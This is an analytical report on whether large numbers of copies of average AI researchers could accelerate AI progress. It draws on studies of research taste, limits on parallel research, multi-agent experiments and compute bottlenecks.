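For publications on artificial intelligence, *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) gives an exponent of 2.84 instead of 2, which means fewer prolific authors. By that formula, 81 per cent of authors have a single paper, and together they account for about 55 per cent of all authorships. Under Price's rule, by contrast, a small elite writes half the literature.

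A paper count can overstate what average researchers contribute, because it gives a minor variation on a known method the same weight as the paper that introduced it. In the sociology of science, the Ortega hypothesis holds that progress comes mainly from the accumulated work of ordinary scientists. Several citation studies support the opposite view, the Newton hypothesis. They found that the most important papers mostly cite other important papers by a small number of outstanding people, and that minor papers also draw on those people's work much more than on one another.

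Citations probably exaggerate the difference between excellent and average researchers. Someone who spends a month making a training run stable, or cleaning a dataset, may contribute a lot to a new model without producing anything that others would cite. Much of the work at an AI company is like this. The citation evidence is therefore more relevant to where new ideas come from than to the engineering that turns them into a better system.

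### Copying people and hiring them

One objection to counting AI copies like human staff is that the copies share the same blind spots. When a critic raised this, Davidson's co-author on a philosophical defence of rapid AI-driven progress answered with a thought experiment about a talented researcher called Ava. A company that hires many more engineers draws on a limited pool of talent, so each new group is worse on average than the last, whereas every duplicate of Ava would be as talented as she is. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, as people do. The co-author concluded that doubling the number of copies should roughly double the research effort.

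The critic agreed about the first few Avas. With more of them, he expected an organisation of people with identical biases to become "a literal groupthink factory". He said science needs disagreement between different personalities.

Both are partly right. Estimates of how steeply returns to research staff diminish come from human workforces, and part of the decline may reflect the falling quality of new hires. Copies of an AI don't get worse as their number grows, so a growing AI workforce could do better than those estimates suggest. But the argument about Ava leaves out that a company hiring a hundred times as many people, though it lowers its average, is also more likely to find someone exceptional. Copying an average researcher keeps the average the same and never produces an exceptional one. Copying is therefore the better way to expand if progress depends on the total amount of work,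 but hiring may be better if it depends on the best few people.

### Choosing the best of many tries

An average researcher sometimes has a very good idea, so a company running a million copies of an average AI researcher could collect a million ideas and use only the best. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, the best of ten independent ideas will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9.

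Greenblatt estimates that the median employee of an AI company is about three standard deviations below its few best researchers, measured across the wider field. If ideas vary as much as researchers do, the best of 1,000 average researchers' ideas would be comparable to a typical idea from one of those top researchers. Going from 1,000 ideas to a million would put the best idea only about 50% further above average.

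But the company has to know which idea is best. Suppose it relies on a judge, human or AI, who sees each idea's quality with some random error. The expected quality of the chosen idea is what it would be with a perfect judge, multiplied by the correlation between the judge's scores and the ideas' true quality. That correlation can be calculated from how often the judge picks the better of two random ideas. The table shows the expected quality of the chosen idea, in standard deviations above the mean.

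| How often the judge picks the better of two ideas | Chosen from 1,000 | Chosen from a million |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 77 per cent of the time | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 64 per cent | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 60 per cent | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 50 per cent (guessing) | 0 | 0 |

Here, a company with 1,000 ideas and a judge who is right 64 per cent of the time would gain more by raising the judge's accuracy to 77 per cent than by multiplying its workforce by a thousand to get a million ideas.

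The gain shrinks further if the copies are similar. If half the variation in quality comes from something all the copies share, such as the same misunderstanding of the problem, choosing among them can't improve that half. The best of a million tries, as picked by a perfect judge, then falls from 4.9 standard deviations to 3.4. If nine-tenths is shared, it falls to 1.5. With half the variation shared and a judge who is right 64 per cent of the time about the resulting ideas, a million tries give about 1.5 standard deviations, as much as a perfect judge would get from ten independent tries.

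The bell curve may understate the value of the best ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers' value has a lognormal distribution, in which each step up multiplies value instead of adding to it. If the value of ideas is also lognormal and doubles with each standard deviation, an idea 4.9 standard deviations above a typical one is about 29 times as valuable. Poor judgment then loses even more value, since an idea 2.1 standard deviations up is only about four times as valuable. A judge's errors could also be worse than random, because an idea that appeals to the judge for a bad reason is more likely to turn up among a million candidates than among a thousand.

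### Can AI tell which ideas will work?

The judge in this illustration needs research taste. *TastyBench*, a LessWrong post, divides it into strategic taste (choosing the problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). It describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks better experiments gets more out of the same chips.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, by Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), provides the most encouraging evidence for AI judges. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked models which method had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was then right on 77 per cent of 1,585 later pairs, each including at least one method published after the model's training data ended. Without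 the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, and other leading models of the time did little better.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 specialists in language processing and gave them 45 of the pairs, with five people judging each. The specialists' majority verdict was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the AI system was right 64.4 per cent of the time. Counting only the best performer on each topic raised the human score to 60 per cent, but Wen and colleagues picked those people after seeing the results. The specialists were often misled by methods that had impressive mathematics but didn't work.

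The system then judged 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and existing methods. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6 per cent). Guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that the skill carries over to new ideas. This test is the closest to what an AI company would need.

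The specialists' poor results are hard to reconcile with the survey answer that experiment selection accounts for a factor of 3.25 between median and best researchers. If professionals can't predict which method wins, perhaps good taste is rarer or less useful than they believe. But these specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair and worked only from summaries. In a real project, a researcher can run a small test, see an odd result and change direction, and much of a good researcher's advantage may come from doing that well. Predicting which of two finished methods wins is also a poor measure of who would have thought of either one.

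Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) followed up with *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, for which they trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on pairs from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without special training. A company could run a model of that size over huge numbers of proposals at little cost. However, the main test set covered the same years as the training set, so this was less a test of forecasting than Wen and colleagues' study was.

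AI judges have done worse in other tests. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared how models and experienced researchers chose between proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs where the researchers held strong views, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, while one human would agree with the rest an estimated 77 per cent of the time. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the humans had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model used very few tokens, so neither may have given a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a flawed method before anyone runs it, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. Models often approved unsound ideas. In *TastyBench*, leading models did badly at predicting which papers would gather citations fastest, though the researchers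 who built the test doubt that citations are a good measure of taste.

A personal blog, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, reports a more favourable result second-hand. In the test, Claude models proposed the next step in a research project. Another Claude, which could see how the project turned out, compared each proposal with what the human had done. Opus 4.7 won half the time and Mythos won 60 per cent of the time. The comparisons seem to start just before the human took a detour, which would give the AI an advantage.

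### What happens when a company asks for more ideas

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested whether larger numbers of AI proposals come closer to what human researchers do. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, asked them for research proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of these with the papers that people published in 2026. On ideas, the AI proposals matched the human papers only 18 per cent as closely as the human papers matched one another.

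Zhong and colleagues then increased the number of proposals from two of the models by 3.8 to 17 times. The match improved slightly but levelled off far below the human level. The copies often found the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same way of solving them.

Repetition was fairly easy to reduce, but it was only part of the problem. When the agents chose their own topics in machine-learning systems, the model K2 Horizon scored 49 per cent on a measure of variety in ideas, compared with 85 per cent for the human papers. Assigning each agent a topic raised the score to 83 per cent, but the proposals still didn't match human work much better.

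To test whether AI proposals that differ from every human paper might be better, Zhong and colleagues had eleven experienced reviewers assess 192 AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the human papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success. The proposals with no human counterpart did worst, scoring 26 points below comparable human papers.

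The result is weaker evidence about the strongest systems, because most of the six models were small or cheap. Matching human papers is also a doubtful measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest marks from reviewers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few and scored above the human papers for soundness and contribution. Zhong and colleagues also measured whole sets of proposals without selecting the best, so a company that is good at judging proposals could do better than their averages suggest.

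People have had to do some of that picking themselves. Wen and colleagues describe an AI-written paper that was accepted at a workshop. The AI's developers started with 256 candidate papers and chose three by hand because AI judges were unreliable. Reviewers accepted one of the three.

Selection works much better when a computer can score the results. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct specific safety failures in a model, using benchmarks to measure progress, and the best method they found outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. In work like that, a company can try its average researchers' ideas and keep the best one, so it doesn't need to predict which is good. In Wen and colleagues' study, human researchers spent 103 hours implementing each idea. AI copies could take over that work, but every trial would still use experiment compute.

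## How much research can be done in parallel?

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many cars, because it can repeat everything it did before. Doubling the researchers on a problem may not double the number of new ideas, because two teams can find the same one, as Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

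AI agents doing research can duplicate each other's work even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents worked on libexpat, a software library for reading XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them built the same two features, and neither second version improved the best score. Each agent could see what the other had finished but couldn't reliably see what it was about to try. In one case an agent had announced its plan, but the other would have had to reread the right note to find out.

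Economists allow for duplication with an exponent called λ (lambda):

pace of progress ∝ (research effort)^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of effort, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. To go ten times faster again, the company needs another hundredfold increase in researchers.

The table shows how much faster research would go at a company with 2,000 research staff if it added AI copies as productive as those staff.

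| λ | With 100,000 copies | With 2 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51× | 1,001× |
| 0.75 | 19× | 178× |
| 0.5 | 7× | 32× |
| 0.4 | 5× | 16× |
| 0.2 | 2.2× | 4× |

People who write about AI research often assume values in the lower half of this table. In Davidson's illustration, tripling the number of researchers makes research 1.5 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.37. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central guess implies 0.32, though it also allows for a shortage of experiment compute. Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times the effort would make progress ten times as fast, which implies 0.17. At that value, even 2 million copies would only triple the pace.

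Some duplication is worthwhile. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) builds a mathematical model around a conclusion from RAND's work for the US Air Force that parallel projects may be the most efficient approach in the early, cheaper stages of development. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) finds that the less likely each approach is to succeed, the more approaches are worth supporting.

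If an average researcher has an independent 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 40 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred will succeed 99 per cent of the time. Excellent researchers with a 50 per cent chance would need only about seven attempts to reach 99 per cent. So a company can put more average researchers than excellent ones on the same problem before extra researchers add little, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

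### Where estimates of λ come from

Most estimates compare what countries or industries put into research with what they get out. Economists usually measure input by spending or the number of full-time researchers, and output by patents or productivity growth, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods. The survey cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

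The estimates vary too much to be very useful. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier results for the corresponding exponent that run from 0.10 to 0.85. With a hundred times the effort, research would go 1.6 times as fast at the bottom of that range and 50 times as fast at the top. Several patent-based estimates fall between 0.12 and 0.34, but patent counts, like paper counts, don't reflect how important each item is.

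Better data of the same kind might not help much, because it is hard to separate duplication from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If a field's workforce grows tenfold over thirty years and the pace of progress stays the same, that could be because researchers are duplicating each other's work or because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

History gives a better estimate of the returns to research effort, *r*, which combine the two effects. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, takes an *r* of about 1.25 for software from earlier work, assumes that λ is 0.4, and calculates how quickly ideas must be getting harder to find. A different λ would fit the same *r*, and another calculation in GATE's documentation uses 0.14. With a hundred times the effort, research would go about six times as fast if λ is 0.4, but less than twice as fast if it is 0.14. So even if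 *r* were known exactly, the initial speedup from adding AI researchers would remain very uncertain.

λ may also fall as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a rapidly growing AI workforce might first divide up the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, which would leave work that is harder to share out. If so, estimates from human workforces that grew by a few per cent a year would be too optimistic about a sudden fiftyfold increase.

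### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the λ rule is wrong for very large workforces. Under the rule, enough researchers can produce any pace of progress. At a λ of 0.5, a company could make a year's progress in ten minutes with about 2.8 billion times as many researchers. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

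He proposes that useful research effort is the smaller of two amounts:

useful effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that current tools can put to use)

He calls whatever raises the second amount "parallelization technology". In the robot factory, this could be an accurate simulator of the production line that lets many engineers test changes at once. His example from AI research is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents.

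Suppose λ is 0.5 and a company's tools let it use at most ten times the effort of its present staff. Adding 100,000 copies would then make research about three times as fast, instead of seven times. Adding 2 million would have the same effect, because the company couldn't use any copies beyond the first 18,000.

Trammell thinks this limit has seldom mattered, because the number of researchers grew slowly enough for tools to improve alongside it. An AI workforce could grow many times over in a year. Better tools would raise the limit, but developing them is also research and subject to the same limit.

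He gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. One is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen in order. A training run is a long series of calculations, many of which need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but each experiment gets shorter only with technical advances such as faster chips. A company also can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, so researchers have to use the results of one round to choose what to try in the next.

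The other reason is that coordination gets harder as the number of copies grows. Copies have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. If each of 100,000 copies summarized its day in 100 tokens, reading all the summaries would take 10 million tokens, 20 times what Chan and colleagues estimate an AI writes in doing a researcher's daily work. Each copy would have to read only a selection, and someone would have to choose it well.

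### What the ceiling means for average researchers

In Trammell's model, the long-run effect of automating research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. He describes three cases.

If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce grows, it never limits the workforce, and the standard growth models still apply. A company can then use as many average researchers as it can run, though λ still reduces what each one adds.

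If the ceiling rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, the models that predict an explosion still predict one, but it takes longer. A growing share of the average researchers would have nothing useful to do, so the company would do better to use their chips to run faster or more capable copies.

If the ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster, but progress won't keep accelerating. In that case, running more average researchers can't produce an intelligence explosion.

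A ceiling on parallel research is worse for average AI researchers than for brilliant ones, because the main advantage of average researchers is their number. Trammell doesn't discuss average researchers separately, but he treats improvement in each copy's research taste as a separate way for AI to speed up research. A company that had reached the ceiling would gain nothing by adding average researchers but could still benefit from better ones.

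However, average researchers might be able to raise the limit, because some of the necessary work is ordinary engineering. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that ran over a thousand agent sessions at once. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each chip, yet the chips were busy only 13 per cent of the time because agents reserved them while doing preparatory work that didn't need a chip. After a restart that fixed this and several other faults, the agents tested 3.6 times as many candidates an hour on the same chips, although other progress between the two measurements may have contributed. Adding more agents would probably just have lengthened the queue, but the developers had not yet tested this.

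Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. But he argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, especially as a guide to timing, because hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises.

### Advantages of AI teams, and their shared biases

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies need no training period and can share context and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling when AI takes over from human researchers. Access to the same notes was not enough to prevent the duplicated work on libexpat, but a system that assigned tasks before anyone started could have prevented it.

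Faster copies can also shorten work that has to happen in order, but only the thinking part. If a project has 20 steps, each with a day of thinking and then a day-long experiment, a researcher who thinks ten times as fast finishes in 22 days instead of 40.

Copies of one model share blind spots, which Trammell calls a severe limitation of present systems. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, their biases would be closely related, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies to solve this eventually by training copies differently and letting each keep learning from its own work, since neural networks are much easier to change than brains. AI teams could then become more varied than human ones.

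Giving copies different roles is an easier way to vary them. In *AReaL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Agents that had specialised roles and shared their findings produced faster kernels in all seven comparisons. Their kernels took 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9 per cent less than those of agents that shared findings without roles. These ranges imply that in at least one comparison, agents that shared findings without roles produced slower kernels than agents working independently.

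### Experiments with different numbers of agents

The broadest test so far of how much it helps to run more copies of an AI is by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They ran up to 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, which ranged from GPU kernels to formal proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

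When the copies worked independently, the gains soon levelled off. The first 20 copies achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the improvement that 100 achieved, depending on the task, and the first 50 achieved at least 81 per cent. On four of the tasks, Wang and colleagues also put copies into single teams that shared a forum. Scores rose with team size at first, but teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64 on all four. On two, a team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 copies working alone.

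Splitting the 100 copies into ten separate teams of ten worked much better. On average, the best team scored 27 per cent higher than the best of 100 independent copies, and it beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks. On a task to turn a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best independent copy scored 19.0.

The forum posts help explain why large teams did badly. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly in a small team, but it can leave everyone in a large team pursuing the same approach. The evidence on large teams is fairly weak, since Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten. In the largest teams, the forum's index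 showed only new and unread posts, so better software might have helped.

On three tasks, teams in which a manager agent assigned all the work did worse even than independent copies. The workers had to wait for the manager and could not communicate with each other. Zhou and colleagues' teams also had a leader, but it guided agents who each worked on the whole problem.

Wang and colleagues also compared the small model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger one. A team of ten small copies cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. On the same budget, teams of the small model beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks. This is good evidence that many weaker researchers can sometimes replace a few better ones, at least where a program can pick the best result.

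*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested one, two, four and eight agents on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent had its own chip, and the agents built on each other's solutions in all but one test. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors they would have beaten, with margins of error of about three to four points.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
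|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents did about as well in three hours as one did in 24, so at this small scale they lost nothing to duplicated work. But using eight agents instead of four made almost no difference after the first few hours. This may be partly due to the measure, since places are harder to gain near the top of a ranking. Eight agents that shared nothing with each other ended up about level with a single agent.

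Tests on language-model training, which is closer to what AI companies do, have used fewer agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four independent agents on the same total budget. The four agents did better on three tasks but no better on nanochat, where the aim is to improve a small language model that trains in five minutes. Even on nanochat, four agents working at the same time could get the same result sooner.

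Tan and colleagues found that agents made smaller changes as their record of past attempts grew, whether they worked alone or together. When a team of four periodically deleted everything except its best solution and started again from there, it beat the other arrangements on every task, including nanochat. On a programming contest, a team that had stopped improving gained 9.2 per cent after such a restart, compared with 1.4 per cent when it carried on without one. So some of the levelling-off in these experiments comes from how the agents work, and a simple change can reduce it.

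In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had a team of nine agents work on nanochat and criticise each other's proposals before running them. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that a single agent reached after 65. This saves experiment compute, but the discussion uses extra inference compute. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that ten agents ran 7.4 to 8 times as many trials an hour as one, but does not show that they made discoveries that much faster.

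These limits apply to a single problem. A company with 100,000 AI researchers could assign a hundred to each of a thousand problems. It would then need a thousand problems worth solving at the same time, and solutions that still worked when combined in one model. None of these experiments tested either condition.

### The experiment Trammell proposes

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers would measure how much progress each group made in a fixed period and find the point where extra agents mostly duplicated work or got in each other's way. They would then improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moved. Fixing the period helps to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem over time.

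Wang and colleagues' study comes closest. It ran up to 100 agents for a fixed period, but most of its tasks were very different from language-model training. The nanochat studies used a more suitable problem, but with only four and nine agents.

In the paper behind his proposal, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell also suggests studying the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If each one works without the others, a larger workforce could have found them all at once. If many of them help only once earlier ones are in place, people probably had to find them in order, and a million more average researchers would not have made much difference.

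## Would computing power for experiments hold the AI researchers back?

AI researchers would have to share the chips they use to test ideas, even if a company could divide its research among any number of them. Nobody can reliably tell from theory whether a change to a model will help, so someone has to train a model with the change and compare it with one trained without it. Suppose a company has 2,000 research staff and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 50 chips each. If it adds 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, each researcher, human or AI, has about one chip. The copies also need chips to run on, which may have to come from the same supply.

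Tom Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) before arguing against it. The objection is that AI researchers could at first learn more from the same chips by planning experiments better, but eventually there would be little waste left to remove. Each further discovery would then take more experiments than the last, because the easy ideas would be gone. Progress would slow unless the company got more chips.

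### Why average judgement uses up compute

The shortage of computing power is worse for average researchers because they choose worse experiments and learn less from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this part of research taste by the chip time a researcher needs to reach a given result, so a researcher who needs half as much as another counts as twice as skilled.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey gives a 3.25-fold gap between median researchers and the best ones in choosing experiments. If that gap works like extra compute, median researchers with 100,000 chips learn about as much as the best ones would with 31,000. Adding more median researchers doesn't let the chips run more experiments, so it helps only if the company can pick out their best proposals or if the extra thought makes each experiment more useful.

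However, an AI whose overall output is average may be better than average at designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts eight tasks, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. The models and experts planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder did the programming for all of them. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best human attempt on each task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

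The leading models' efficiency at reaching a good result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, compared with the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback on problems that someone else had chosen. An AI company has to decide which problems are worth a month of its compute, and these tests don't measure that skill.

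Other tests suggest that AI agents often use chips badly. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers reran eight AI research projects with more powerful chips. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers concluded that poor experiment design was holding the agents back. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured how long agents took to reach a fixed result on simulated chips. The median time was 1.44 times that of a well-planned schedule. Even among the 24 runs that kept the chips busy at least 90 per cent of the time, 16 took at least 1.25 times as long as the schedule. The *ComputeWise* figures probably overstate the usual waste, because the researchers kept only tasks on which agents persistently wasted time, and the schedules used information about job lengths that the agents didn't have.

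When agents waste this much computing power, better planning has the same effect as buying more chips. Average researchers could do some of that planning, such as checking results early and stopping experiments that are clearly failing.

### What five AI researchers expected

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each of their colleagues. Each copy had the same skills as the person it replaced but thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much research labour. The company also had enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

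The scenario is closer than most scenarios to a workforce of average researchers, because many of the copies are of ordinary employees. But it also includes 30 copies of each of the company's best people.

According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the five thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. The table gives their separate estimates. The overall pace is calculated from how many years of normal progress they expected in a shorter time. The estimates for bugs, design and smaller experiments apply only to the experimental part of a project.

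| Researcher | One past project | Overall pace | No bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller experiments where possible | Better priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5–3× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | Less than from no bugs | More than from no bugs | About the same as from no bugs |
| 3 | 8–11×, perhaps far more | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
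| 4 | 10× | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | 2–5× | "Massively" faster | Little |
| 5 | No estimate | 3–10× | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× |

Even speeding up progress 20 times is a small gain from 900 times the labour. It corresponds to a λ of 0.44, and a doubling of the pace to only 0.1. These values include the effect of scarce compute as well as duplicated work.

Most of the five said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said researchers already had a queue of experiments waiting for chips, so extra labour wouldn't speed up research enormously. They expected larger gains on small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. Faster coding would let a company test many more ideas at small scale, although some methods show no benefit until the model is large.

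They disagreed about how much better planning could achieve. One thought that competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as the noisy results allow. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a company that found more of them would gain a lot. They also disagreed about what counts as a bug. Companies usually catch coding errors in small tests before a large run, but a researcher can spend weeks on an experiment that answers the wrong question. One of the five said that avoiding such experiments would save a lot of effort. Average researchers would probably be better at catching coding errors than at avoiding these experiments.

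Some useful work needs little computing power for experiments. One researcher said that fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, depends more on talent than on chips. Another suggestion was to look for better prompts and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. A large workforce of average AI researchers could do a lot of this work.

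The estimates are rough. The interviewers found all five people through their professional networks and thought the group best represented researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The estimates for individual sources of improvement are also hard to reconcile with the totals. Researcher 5's four sources multiply to at most about a 1.5-fold gain, so most of the expected 3- to 10-fold gain must come from something else, such as better ideas.

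### How well labour can replace compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If compute gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to do its research at the lowest cost will use about σ per cent more compute per employee.

The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, and complements when σ is below 1. A haulage firm with ten lorries gains almost nothing from hiring a hundred more drivers, so σ for lorries and drivers is close to zero.

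The usual formula is:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Compute and labour each get a weight of ½, following Davidson. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. With compute fixed at 1 and labour raised from 1 to 900, the pace is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/900), or about 2. This is like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for chips. Making the thinking 900 times as fast removes nearly all the thinking time but doesn't shorten the wait, so the project still takes about half as long as before.

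The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labour.

| σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 5× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 30× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 300× | No limit |

Estimates from other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its present pace. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which gives a limit of about 6 times.

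Forethought considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, and thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The industrial estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital often varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. AI researchers can also test an idea on a much smaller model, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. There may also be several ways to improve AI, and only one of them has to work without much compute.

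Davidson's other arguments apply less well to AIs that are only average at research. He points out that the industrial estimates measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Copies of an average AI researcher could be faster, but they wouldn't be smarter until the company had built a better model. Even with smarter AIs, he gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software progress could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year on the same hardware.

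### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected figures on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages.

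Their first version treats research as a combination of staff and compute, and gives a σ of 2.58. As compute became much cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that staff took a smaller share of research spending, as we would expect if compute and labour can replace each other. By the formula above, 900 times the labour would then make research about 300 times as fast.

The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the company's largest models. The cost of those experiments rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly, yet companies spent a larger share of their budgets on them. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers add nothing without more experiments.

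The two versions differ so much because only one assumes that tests must grow with frontier models. Suppose a company's experiment compute is a third of what it uses to train its largest model, and a test needs a thousandth of that training compute. The company can run about 333 tests. If its next model takes ten times as much compute to train, the same chips can still run 333 tests if tests stay the same size, but only 33 if tests have to grow in proportion to training compute.

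Better algorithms don't solve this problem in the second version. They reduce the computing power needed to experiment on a model as good as today's, but the company also uses them to train a better model, and then has to run its experiments on models as good as the new one.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether experiments must get larger. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Davidson notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. This reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run, yet he sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed. That is a good reason to doubt the extreme case in which extra labour adds nothing.

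Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question. They didn't know how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changes in their data, although that number is the key quantity in the second version. Their staff counts also include people who do no research.

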